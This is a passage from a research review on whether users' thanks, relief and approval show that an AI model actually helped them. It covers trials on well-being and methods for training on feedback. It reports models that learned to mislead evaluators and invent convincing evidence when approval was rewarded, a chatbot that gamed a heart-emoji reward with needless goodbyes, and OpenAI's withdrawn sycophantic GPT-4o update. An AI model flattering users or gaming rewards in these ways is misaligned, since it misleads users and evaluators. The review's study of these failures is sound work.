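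Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests they had, because students in a pilot had checked each program with only two or three simple tests. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test that an evaluator wrote and still fail harder ones. The programs were also more difficult to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. The question-answering model learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence.

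Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding actual correctness. These models answered correctly more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was therefore mainly the reward, not the training method.

Both models had about seven billion parameters and were far weaker than current assistants, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. Later evidence is mixed. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 and, according to Bo and colleagues, partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs ratings. But the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested barely changed the share of disempowering replies. A newer model will also give fewer wrong answers, but that doesn't show how convincing the remaining ones are.

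### Users who can check the answer

Approval is a better sign of accuracy when users know the subject or can test the answer at once. How much better depends on what share of users can do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of users thank the assistant for an answer that seems right to them. Users who can check answers thank it only 3% of the time when it is wrong. All other users can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so they thank it 30% of the time in either case.

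| Users who can check | Thanks after a correct answer | Thanks after a wrong answer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 30% | 27.3% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 30% | 16.5% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 30% | 5.7% | 5.3 |
| All | 30% | 3% | 10 |

Even when half the users can check the answer, the ratio stays below 2, because the other half still give thanks for wrong answers. A developer who can tell which users know a subject would do better to count their reactions separately.

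Most of the evidence on users' knowledge is indirect. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, asked people to find replies in their recent conversations that had dissatisfied them. After discarding unsuitable cases, they had 377 GPT-3.5 replies submitted by 94 users. The users also rated how well they understood how language models work.

Accuracy accounted for 17.4% of the complaints from users who rated their knowledge high and 11.8% from those who rated it low. (These figures come from the paper's results; its abstract states the opposite.) The more knowledgeable users also pointed out or queried an error in 18.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% for the others, who complained more often that replies were too general or unoriginal. Across all users, complaints about accuracy made up only 16% of the total but were the most severe, averaging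 6.5 out of 10, which suggests that people do mind wrong answers when they recognise them.

These are shares of the complaints that people chose to submit, so they don't show how many errors either group missed. Kim and colleagues also measured knowledge of language models, not of the subject under discussion. Someone who knows that chatbots invent facts may look harder for errors, but will still struggle to spot one in an answer about lung surgery. In about a third of cases, dissatisfied users did nothing further about the problem, so a grader would have found no complaint in the chat.

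A student in Bo and colleagues' study said that they couldn't really tell when information was wrong in the experiment, but that someone "well-versed in the field" could easily identify it. How much the students knew did not predict who noticed the agreeable chatbot's behaviour, but all of them were near-beginners, so the study provides little evidence about experts.

Trials show that some medical training can help people use a model's answers, though they measured accuracy, not approval. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with access to a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. This contrasts with the results for Bean and colleagues' lay participants, but the cases and tasks also differed, so medical knowledge may not fully explain the gap. More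 expertise doesn't guarantee a larger benefit. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial in which access to a model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well alone.

Immediate results can partly make up for missing knowledge, since a user who can't read a program can still see that it crashed. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, before the model's training, evaluators approved a smaller share of the wrong programs (29.6%) than of the wrong answers about passages (41.0% and 46.7%). The program evaluators were different people and had more time, so being able to run the code may explain only part of the difference.

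But a program that runs correctly once may fail on other inputs. The students' judgments had a correlation of 0.59 with whether a program passed the two simplest tests, the kind of case they were likely to have tried, and 0.49 with whether it passed all the tests. "It works!" is therefore good evidence that the program handled the case the user tested, but weaker evidence that it handles other inputs.

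### Why thanks reveal so little about the mole

The woman with the mole has neither of these advantages. She can't recognise a melanoma, and a false reassurance produces no error message. Once the assistant has told her that the mole is harmless, whether it really is harmless can affect her thanks only if she notices something herself. If she notices nothing, her thanks have the likelihood ratio of 1 given earlier.

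The ratio could be slightly higher in practice, because some people with a melanoma will have seen the mole bleed or change shape and so doubt the reassurance. Shekar and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much higher. Suppose that 95% of users accept a true reassurance and 87% accept a false one. Suppose also, as in the earlier invented example, that 35% of those who accept a reassurance say thanks, as do 10% of those who don't accept it. Thanks then follow 33.75% of true reassurances and 31.75% of false ones, a ratio of about 1.06.

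If 99% of such reassurances are true, a user's thanks raise the probability that a given one is true to about 99.06%. Doubt would be more useful to a grader. On the same assumptions, if the user did not accept the reassurance, that probability would fall to about 97.4%, and the chance of a missed melanoma would rise from 1% to 2.6%.

A user's relief gives the grader no information about the mole beyond the assistant's verdict, which the grader has already read. Across all conversations about moles, including those in which the assistant recommends seeing a doctor, relieved users will have benign moles somewhat more often than other users do, but only because an assistant with any skill calls benign moles harmless more often than malignant ones. In the test of GPT-5.2 described earlier, the model called 55.2% of benign lesions benign, and 43.5% of malignant ones, a ratio of about 1.3.

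## Relief at the end of a chat and welfare weeks later

People also bring assistants problems that checking a fact can't settle, such as an unhappy marriage or a job they want to leave. In these cases, the user's later welfare matters most. Several trials of general-purpose chatbots have measured it, and in those trials, how users felt right after a chat was a poor predictor of which kind of chat would leave them better off. The trials mostly used surveys to measure feelings and opinions, so applying their results to thanks or relief in a transcript is again an inference.

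### A trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with 2,302 British adults. Each participant chose to answer questions about their health, career or relationships. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups. Eight groups discussed the chosen topic with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The model's instructions varied across these groups in how much they emphasised safety and concrete advice, and in whether they included the participant's personal details. The ninth group talked to the same model about a hobby or interest.

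Participants filled in well-being questionnaires before the chat, immediately after it, and two to three weeks later. The questions covered depression, anxiety, sleep, mood, work and social life, and the researchers combined the answers into a single score. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up.

By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, because GPT-4o also made suggestions about hobbies. The advice groups were still no better off than the hobby group. Their well-being score was 0.09 lower immediately after the chat and 0.02 lower at follow-up, though the follow-up difference was indistinguishable from zero.

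It is unclear whether the advice groups felt worse after the chat than before it. Luettgau and colleagues write in their summary that personal advice temporarily reduced well-being, but in their discussion they describe the result as a temporary lift from talking about hobbies. Someone who has just spent 20 minutes discussing a difficult marriage has an obvious reason to feel less cheerful than someone who has been discussing gardening, even if the marriage conversation was more useful. A developer who judged these chats by how people felt at the end would have preferred the ones about hobbies, which had no lasting advantage.

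Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either kind of chat was better than none. It also tested a single conversation, and some good advice, particularly about careers, takes longer than three weeks to help.

The averages don't seem to hide a group of people whom the advice harmed. Depression or anxiety symptoms worsened markedly by the follow-up in roughly 6–8% of participants, but the rate was about the same in every group. The trial is weaker evidence about the safety of an ordinary chatbot, because a second model screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful. Without this filter, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one such reply.

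### Believing that the advice helped

At the follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues also asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who said they had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. They also had somewhat higher well-being scores, relative to where they had started. The hobby group showed the same pattern, which weakens the evidence that the advice itself worked.

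| Difference between people who followed the advice and people who didn't | Personal advice | Hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| "Made me feel better", five-point scale | +1.00 | +0.98 |
| Change in well-being score immediately after the chat | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Change in well-being score two to three weeks later | +0.11 | +0.17 |

One possible explanation is that acting on any sensible suggestion, even one about a hobby, is good for people. Another is that people who are ready to change something in their lives are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Some participants may have said they followed the advice and felt better because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. The trial can't separate these explanations, because it did not randomly assign anyone to follow the advice.

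A user may come back to an old conversation and write, "I did what you suggested and I feel much better." This message is more informative than thanks at the end of the first chat because the user has now tried the advice. But showing that the advice caused the improvement would still require knowing whether similar people improved as much without it.

Participants who said immediately after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report later that they had. After Luettgau and colleagues accounted for this intention, ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not detectably improve predictions of who would follow it. So a user writing "I'll try that" may be reasonable evidence that they will, although the researchers measured intentions in a survey and relied on people's own reports of what they did.

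An intention to act on advice is a good sign only if the advice is good. Over 60% of participants reported following advice even when a model had rated its stakes as high. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow the advice when GPT-4o had flattered them more. This is a correlation, but it suggests flattery could lead people to act on advice as well as approve of it.

### Mood that improves during a conversation

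A user who starts a conversation miserable and finishes it cheerful might have felt better without it. People often start these conversations when they feel unusually bad, and an unusually bad mood tends to improve anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A grader who compares a user's first messages with their last could therefore overestimate how much the conversation helped.

Suppose a man's mood is usually about 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. He opens a chat when it is 40, and an hour later, after the chat, it is 52. If he had made dinner instead, it would have risen to 50 in that hour. His messages may reflect the full rise of 12 points, but the chat caused only 2 of them.

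The order of a conversation also makes users appear to improve. People tend to describe the problem first and say goodbye last. A chat that begins "I've had an awful day" and ends "thanks, goodnight" goes from negative to positive even if the user feels no better.

Counting such improvements can also reward help that doesn't last. Suppose the woman with the mole starts to worry again a week later, asks the assistant a second time, and again feels relieved. Her transcripts now show two successful conversations, but would have shown only one if the first reassurance had lasted.

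Some users' moods improve on their own during a chat. A developer can control for this by randomly giving users one of two versions of an assistant and comparing the changes in mood, because both groups should include about the same share of these users. But this only shows which version makes people sound happier by the end of the chat, and that version may be no better for them a month later.

### Appeal that wears off

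Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week comparison of this kind in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They studied relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings, and expressing interest in a bond with the user. They made five versions of the open model Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly, using a steering vector, which is a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait.

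The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday, some about personal topics and others about politics. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first six rows are in points out of 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
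|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful the model was, whole month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Mood after a conversation, whole month | +2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 (not significant) |

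After one conversation, participants clearly preferred the friendlier versions of the models. Most of that advantage disappeared within the month, as participants found the friendly versions slightly less engaging each time and the cold ones slightly more engaging. The improvement in mood after chatting to a friendly version also shrank.

The measure of emotional health combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, and the estimated difference between versions was precise. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, a random user of a relationship-seeking version would have had better emotional health than a random user of a relationship-avoiding version only about 51% of the time.

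Kirk and colleagues use a distinction from addiction research to explain why people might continue to value something that no longer pleases them. Liking is the pleasure people get from an experience, and wanting is the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but people sometimes want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking with ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was, and wanting with sadness at the end of conversations.

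For 23% of participants, wanting rose over the month while liking fell, meaning they became attached to something they were tiring of. The relationship-seeking versions led to about one extra case of this for every 23 people who used them instead of the relationship-avoiding ones. The most common pattern was for both wanting and liking to rise, which happened in 45% of participants.

At the end of the trial, participants could choose to say goodbye to the model, an action that resembles thanks. Doing so took extra time and earned them nothing. About 44% said goodbye, and they were much sadder about conversations ending than those who didn't (66 out of 100, compared with 36). In a separate group who had talked to the model only once, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high.

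In this trial, a warm goodbye was associated with attachment to the model, though a grader would probably count it as a sign of a good conversation. A month of conversations with the friendlier versions produced no measurable gain in emotional or social health over the colder ones. Goodbyes were also fairly common among people with the coldest version, and 16% of those who said goodbye to it felt worse afterwards.

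Results for personal conversations followed a similar course to those for the friendly models. At first, participants who discussed emotional topics liked the model about 4 points more than those who discussed politics. Over the whole month, they found it about 4 points less helpful and ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations). In the ChatGPT data described earlier, relationships and personal reflection were among the topics with the highest ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied messages. The topics that get the most approval may therefore not be the ones where an assistant most improves people's welfare.

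The participants were paid to talk to the model every day, so unlike ordinary users, they couldn't stop when it bored them. Its appeal may therefore have seemed to fall more steeply than it would among people who keep using a chatbot by choice.

A shorter study also found that opinions of a chatbot change with use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a model that remembered earlier conversations, some used one that had details from a survey they had filled in, and the rest used one with no personal information. Repeated use affected how competent and useful participants found the model, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did.

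Akbulut and colleagues last measured participants after the fifth conversation, so their study is not evidence about welfare weeks later. They also excluded people who missed a session, which may have removed some of those who liked the model least. But if opinions can change within five days, a rating or a "thank you" from the first conversation may not even predict what that user will think by the end of the week.

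### Affirmation over three weeks

For the longest study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (mentioned earlier), researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an affirming, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where agreement might do harm, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

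After their conversations, people who used the affirming version felt better and more understood than those who used the neutral one. They also found the conversations more helpful and intended more strongly to act on the advice. A developer who looked only at these reactions would have chosen the affirming version, but it did no more for people's emotional well-being over the three weeks than the neutral or challenging version.

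People with the affirming version were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group). The effect is small. If you drew one person at random from each group, the one with the neutral version would be more satisfied about 56% of the time. The researchers planned this measure as exploratory, so the result needs confirmation.

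They suggest that the affirming model changed people's point of comparison for their friends and family. In the neutral group, participants felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the affirming group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and a statistical analysis linked this smaller gap to the lower satisfaction. The affirming model came closer to making participants feel as understood as other people did, which may have made ordinary conversations seem less special. It did not make participants feel significantly less understood by other people.

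Relief can also affect what a user does next. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had discussed a personal problem with the affirming model felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough. If they were right, they no longer needed to trouble a friend. But if the model had agreed with a bad plan, this feeling might keep them from talking to someone who would have objected. In the three-week study, people who used the affirming model did not spend less time with others, though they may still have discussed their problems with them less.

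In another experiment, 500 people tried all three versions of the model, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other versions to say that it gave the most useful advice. A user who thanks such a model may be sincerely grateful for feeling understood. One can count that feeling as a benefit in itself, but in this study it did not bring better emotional well-being later.

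### Affectionate messages and lonely users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that can be used to compare what users wrote with how they were doing. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to type or speak to it and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

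On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, because the study had no group without a chatbot. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so heavy use might have been a result of a bad month as well as a cause.

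Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, built 25 classifiers that use a language model to look for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. They ran these on conversations from ChatGPT's customers and from the trial. Among about 400 especially heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode who answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to have more conversations with such cues. This suggests that the classifiers capture something about how heavy users relate to the assistant.

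In the trial, however, emotional cues were more common among participants who had been lonelier at the start and among the heaviest users, who tended to report more dependence. If a lonely man tells an assistant that he loves talking to it, his message may reflect his loneliness more than what the assistant has done for him. A developer who counted affectionate messages as successes could get a high score because the product attracts lonely people.

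Phang and colleagues compared two spoken versions of ChatGPT, one with an engaging personality and one with a more distant, professional manner. The engaging version showed more emotional cues, but its users did not show correspondingly more. The study tested emotional language rather than thanks, and typed chats may differ from speech. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that whatever raises users' ratings will also show in what they say.

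Approval was not consistently linked to better or worse outcomes either. Participants who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more dependent on it by the end, while those who thought it recognised and cared about their feelings tended to socialise more with other people. Fang and colleagues did not vary trust or perceived empathy experimentally, so they treat these correlations as ideas for future studies.

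### Relief that predicts welfare without causing it

Most of these results compare groups, so they don't show that a user's relief is unrelated to that user's later welfare. Relief might well predict later welfare, but that isn't evidence that the assistant helped if the user would have done just as well without it.

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, half having a good month and half a bad one, and it has no lasting effect on any of them. Among those having a good month, 70% express relief after a chat and 80% are doing well four weeks later. Among those having a bad month, both figures are 40%. Within each group, relief and later welfare are unrelated.

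| | Doing well later | Not doing well later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed relief | 360 | 190 | 550 |
| No relief | 240 | 210 | 450 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Of the users who expressed relief, 65% are doing well later, compared with 53% of the rest. Relief therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 as evidence that a user will be doing well later. It is not evidence that the assistant helped, because the assistant helped nobody.

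The opposite mistake is also possible, because two assistants can have the same average effect on later welfare even if one of them helps some users a great deal and harms others. Relief might be common among the users it helped, and a comparison of averages would miss this. To detect it, researchers would have to test whether the difference in later welfare between the assistants varies with the kind of user or problem.

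### Chatbots designed to improve well-being

These trials tested general-purpose models, sometimes with special instructions. Luettgau and colleagues warn that systems designed for mental health may have different effects. Such a system can use conversation to get people to do something else that helps them, so it can be useful even if the chat itself doesn't make them feel better.

Flourish, an app launched in 2024, has a chatbot called Sunnie that holds short conversations with users and then suggests activities drawn from research on well-being. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of the app among American college students. The paper cites an earlier finding that structured conversations with a chatbot can improve well-being in the short term, but notes that this finding came from a single measurement in a laboratory.

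They designed the trial to distinguish between raising well-being and preventing a decline. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that students with an app score 60 for well-being at the start of term and 60 just before their exams, while similar students without it fall from 60 to 55. The app has prevented a 5-point drop, but its users feel no better than before. They have no particular reason to express relief, and a grader looking for improvement in their messages would find none.

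## What happens when expressed satisfaction is used as a reward

Besides using users' reactions to judge finished conversations, a developer can use them as a reward in training. The model then becomes more likely to give the kind of reply people say thanks for, whether or not it helps the user.

### How training can weaken the signal

In the first invented example, an assistant helped 70% of its users, and 30% of the helped users and 20% of the others said thanks. Suppose the developer trains it to get more thanks. Afterwards it helps only 60% of users, but 60% of the helped users and 55% of the others say thanks.

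| Out of 1,000 conversations | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Helped users | 700 | 600 |
| Helped users who say thanks | 210 | 360 |
| Unhelped users who say thanks | 60 | 220 |
| All users who say thanks | 270 | 580 |
| Likelihood ratio of thanks | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Chance that a user who says thanks was helped | 78% | 62% |

The number of users who say thanks more than doubles, while 100 fewer users get help. A user who thanks the trained assistant has a 62% chance of having been helped, which is lower than the 70% chance for a randomly chosen user of the old assistant.

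The developer might not notice. Suppose it had followed up with users before the training and correctly found that those who said thanks had a 78% chance of having been helped, and those who said nothing had a 67% chance. If it applied those figures to the trained assistant, it would conclude that 73% of users were getting help, a slight improvement. The figures were right for the old model's replies, but training has changed the replies.

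Training could also raise the rate of thanks by making the assistant help more people, but in this example the gain is small. If the assistant helped 80% of users, and users were no more inclined to say thanks than before, the rate would rise only from 27% to 28%. Even if it helped everyone, the rate would be just 30%. Making users more inclined to say thanks, for example by flattering them, can raise the reward much further.

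### Early experiments with users' later messages

The side effects depend on which user reaction a developer optimizes for. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment using 3.1 million messages that people had sent to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot. The researchers trained classifiers to predict how a user would respond to a given reply, for example at length or with joy. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the researchers kept the one with the best prediction. This method doesn't retrain the chatbot, but it favours the same kinds of reply that a reward would.

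GPT-3.5 labelled the chosen replies for unwanted behaviour, and paid raters compared them with the ordinary chatbot's replies. The last column gives the share of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the share it lost.

| Reaction that the chosen reply was likely to get | Controversial | Unfriendly | Insincere | Raters' net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chatbot) | 17% | 9% | 20% | – |
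| Any reply at all | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21% | −1 |
| A reply of at least 20 words | 17% | 12.5% | 20% | +12 |
| A positive reply of at least 5 words | 9.5% | 6% | 20% | +6.5 |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | 8.5% | 6% | 22.5% | +9.5 |

Choosing replies that would keep the user talking made the chatbot more provocative. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have antagonised people into answering. Raters still liked the replies chosen to draw long answers from users best, although more of those replies were unfriendly.

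Positive sentiment and joy did better, which gives some support to rewarding happy users. But the labels mostly covered manners, so they would not flag a false reassurance about a mole as controversial or unfriendly. Insincerity, the label closest to flattery, did not fall. Pang and colleagues also warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy might avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day. Picking the best of 20 replies also optimises for the reward less strongly than thousands of training steps would.

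### From a user's message to a reward

The simplest way to turn a message into a number is to look for particular words, as Hao, Mehri and colleagues did in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026). Their system keeps notes on a user's preferences, such as wanting to see every step of a derivation, and chooses a few to show the model with each request. It then scores the user's next message. Words such as "thanks" and "continue" add at most 1 point, and words such as "incorrect" and "redo" subtract 1. The system limits the total to between −1 and 1, and gives it less weight if the user seems to have changed the subject.

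The system compares this score, r, with a running average of the same user's scores, b:

advantage = g × (r − b)

new b = (1 − α) × b + α × r

The value g, between 0 and 1, is a rough guess at how much the notes caused the reaction, and α sets how quickly the average, b, changes. A positive advantage makes the system more likely to choose similar notes for that user. Subtracting the average is a sensible way to handle polite users. If someone says thanks every time, b approaches 1 and another "thanks" has almost no effect, while an "incorrect" from the same person counts for nearly −2 before the system multiplies by g.

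Only the choice of notes changes in this system. The language model stays the same, so it has little opportunity to learn flattery.

A second problem is deciding which part of a long conversation caused the reaction. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for customer-service agents, which may send several messages and look up several records before the customer writes again. Its method attributes each reaction to everything the agent did since the customer's previous message.

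A language model played the customer and privately recorded what it was doing with each message. Confirming a step, supplying information the agent had asked for or ending the conversation counted as +1. A vague message counted as 0, and asking for clarification, challenging a solution or changing the goal counted as −1. Zhao and colleagues stress that these labels describe progress, not sentiment. Real customers don't supply such labels, so a developer would have to infer them, for example with a classifier that reads the customer's next message.

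The agent attempts each task several times, and the method compares the label f with the labels at the same point in the other attempts:

A_reaction = (f − mean of f) / (standard deviation of f)

A_total = A_outcome + 0.5 × A_reaction

A_outcome compares final results in the same way, based on whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state. Suppose six of eight attempts get +1 and two get −1. The six each receive about +0.6 and the two about −1.7. If all eight get +1, they all receive 0, so a reaction that every attempt gets provides no training signal.

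### Learning from corrections

Thanks are too rare in most chat logs to train on alone. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat. Only 1.25% were positive feedback, while 26.5% were further attempts at a request with some feedback on the previous reply. Their first method therefore uses the corrections. The model rewrites its original reply in the light of the user's feedback, and training makes the rewrite (y⁺) more likely and the original (y⁻) less likely by increasing this quantity:

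log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and π₀ is that probability before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds to each pair. To guard against harmful requests, Jin and colleagues discard a rewrite if a separate reward model scores it below the original. Their second method uses a reward model, given a summary of the user's preferences, to pick the best and worst of 64 replies, and involves no reaction.

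Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on whatever the user writes next, without classifying it. They show the model that next message and ask how likely it would then have been to write each word of its earlier reply:

A = log( P(word | conversation and next message) / P(word | conversation) )

Training reinforces words with a positive A and discourages those with a negative one. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet, requests only YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. The extra words are less likely given the complaint, so training discourages them. If the user changes the subject instead, most values of A are close to zero.

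A message of thanks would presumably change these probabilities too. If a model were shown that the woman with the mole will write "thank you, such a relief", the word "harmless" would become more likely in its reply, because her relief suggests that the reply was reassuring. Training would then reinforce "harmless" whether or not the mole is a melanoma. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test a case like this, but they acknowledge that the method cannot by itself tell benign signals from adversarial ones. They also prove that, under idealised assumptions, it maximises the user's own unstated reward, which is a good target only if the user knows enough to want the right thing.

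The table shows what these four methods gained. In each pair, the second figure is for a comparable model or system without the method.

| Study | What the method learned from | Result | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Words such as "thanks" and "incorrect" | 55.2% of tasks solved, against 54.4% (could be chance) | Maths solutions and tests of code |
| Zhao and colleagues | Progress or friction in the next message | 40.6% of tasks solved, against 34.7%, and 52.7% against 42.5% with a larger model | Final state of the database |
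| Jin and colleagues | Rewrites based on corrections | 31.8% on reasoning problems, against 26.5% | Known answers |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | The whole next message | 63.3% on knowledge questions, against 62.5% | Known answers |

All four results are shares of tasks solved or questions answered correctly, so they don't depend on users' reactions. They also don't measure whether real users were better off, and the first two studies and the reasoning part of the third used simulated users.

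The keyword method's clearest benefit was efficiency. Hao and colleagues' simulated users wrote about 7% less with it than with an alternative in which the model wrote itself a summary after each session, and fewer sessions ran out of time (26.4%, against 28.8%). Without the learned part, the same system solved only 52.0% of tasks and ran out of time in 44.3% of sessions, so the weak reward seemed to improve the system's choice of notes.

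Most of Zhao and colleagues' gain came from phone-company tasks, where customers followed instructions on their own devices and reported what happened. With the larger model, success on one set of these tasks rose from 26% to 84%, although the agents had trained only on airline and shop tasks. In a single run with the smaller model, assigning the labels at random removed the overall gain and reversing them cut success to 15%, so the content of the reactions mattered.

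Positive reactions rose from 70% to 83% during that training. This resembles the invented example, but here the agents also improved. The share of tasks on which every attempt succeeded went up, and the share on which every attempt failed went down. A developer who saw only the reactions could not have told whether the agents had improved. Zhao and colleagues could tell because they checked the database, and they kept the result of that check as the larger part of the reward.

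### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with real users of Meta's chatbot. The reward was based on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply, not on what they wrote. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart, then added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million user prompts.

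| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Rewarding hearts in training produced more of them. But as the weight on hearts rose, the helpfulness score, which comes from a model trained on expert annotators' preferences, fell. That score doesn't measure benefit either, and adding any new goal leaves less room to improve on the old ones. Still, a developer who judged the versions only by hearts would have chosen the one with the lowest helpfulness score.

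The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward through a feature that only correlates with good results. Users often gave a heart as they finished a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. After training with the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye when nobody was leaving. In one conversation, it repeatedly wished a user a fantastic rest of the day while the user typed gibberish.

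Both trained versions also asked about half as many questions at the end of their replies. A reward for thanks might instead increase these questions, since users may answer "Does that help?" with "yes, thanks". The side effects depend on when users tend to give the signal, which a developer may not know until after training.

Han and colleagues found that the chatbot's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained on its scores, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. But it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes marked down appropriate refusals.

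New users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly for this reason, though returning doesn't prove that those users benefited.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar reward was part of an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version of GPT-4o as trying to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

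The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour more agreeable replies. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combined changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't isolate their effect.

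OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the sycophantic update. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judged such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. Because thumbs ratings were used in both training and testing, a model that had learned to please people would do well on both. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test looked specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

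OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. These are commitments rather than results, and OpenAI did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

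### Simulated users

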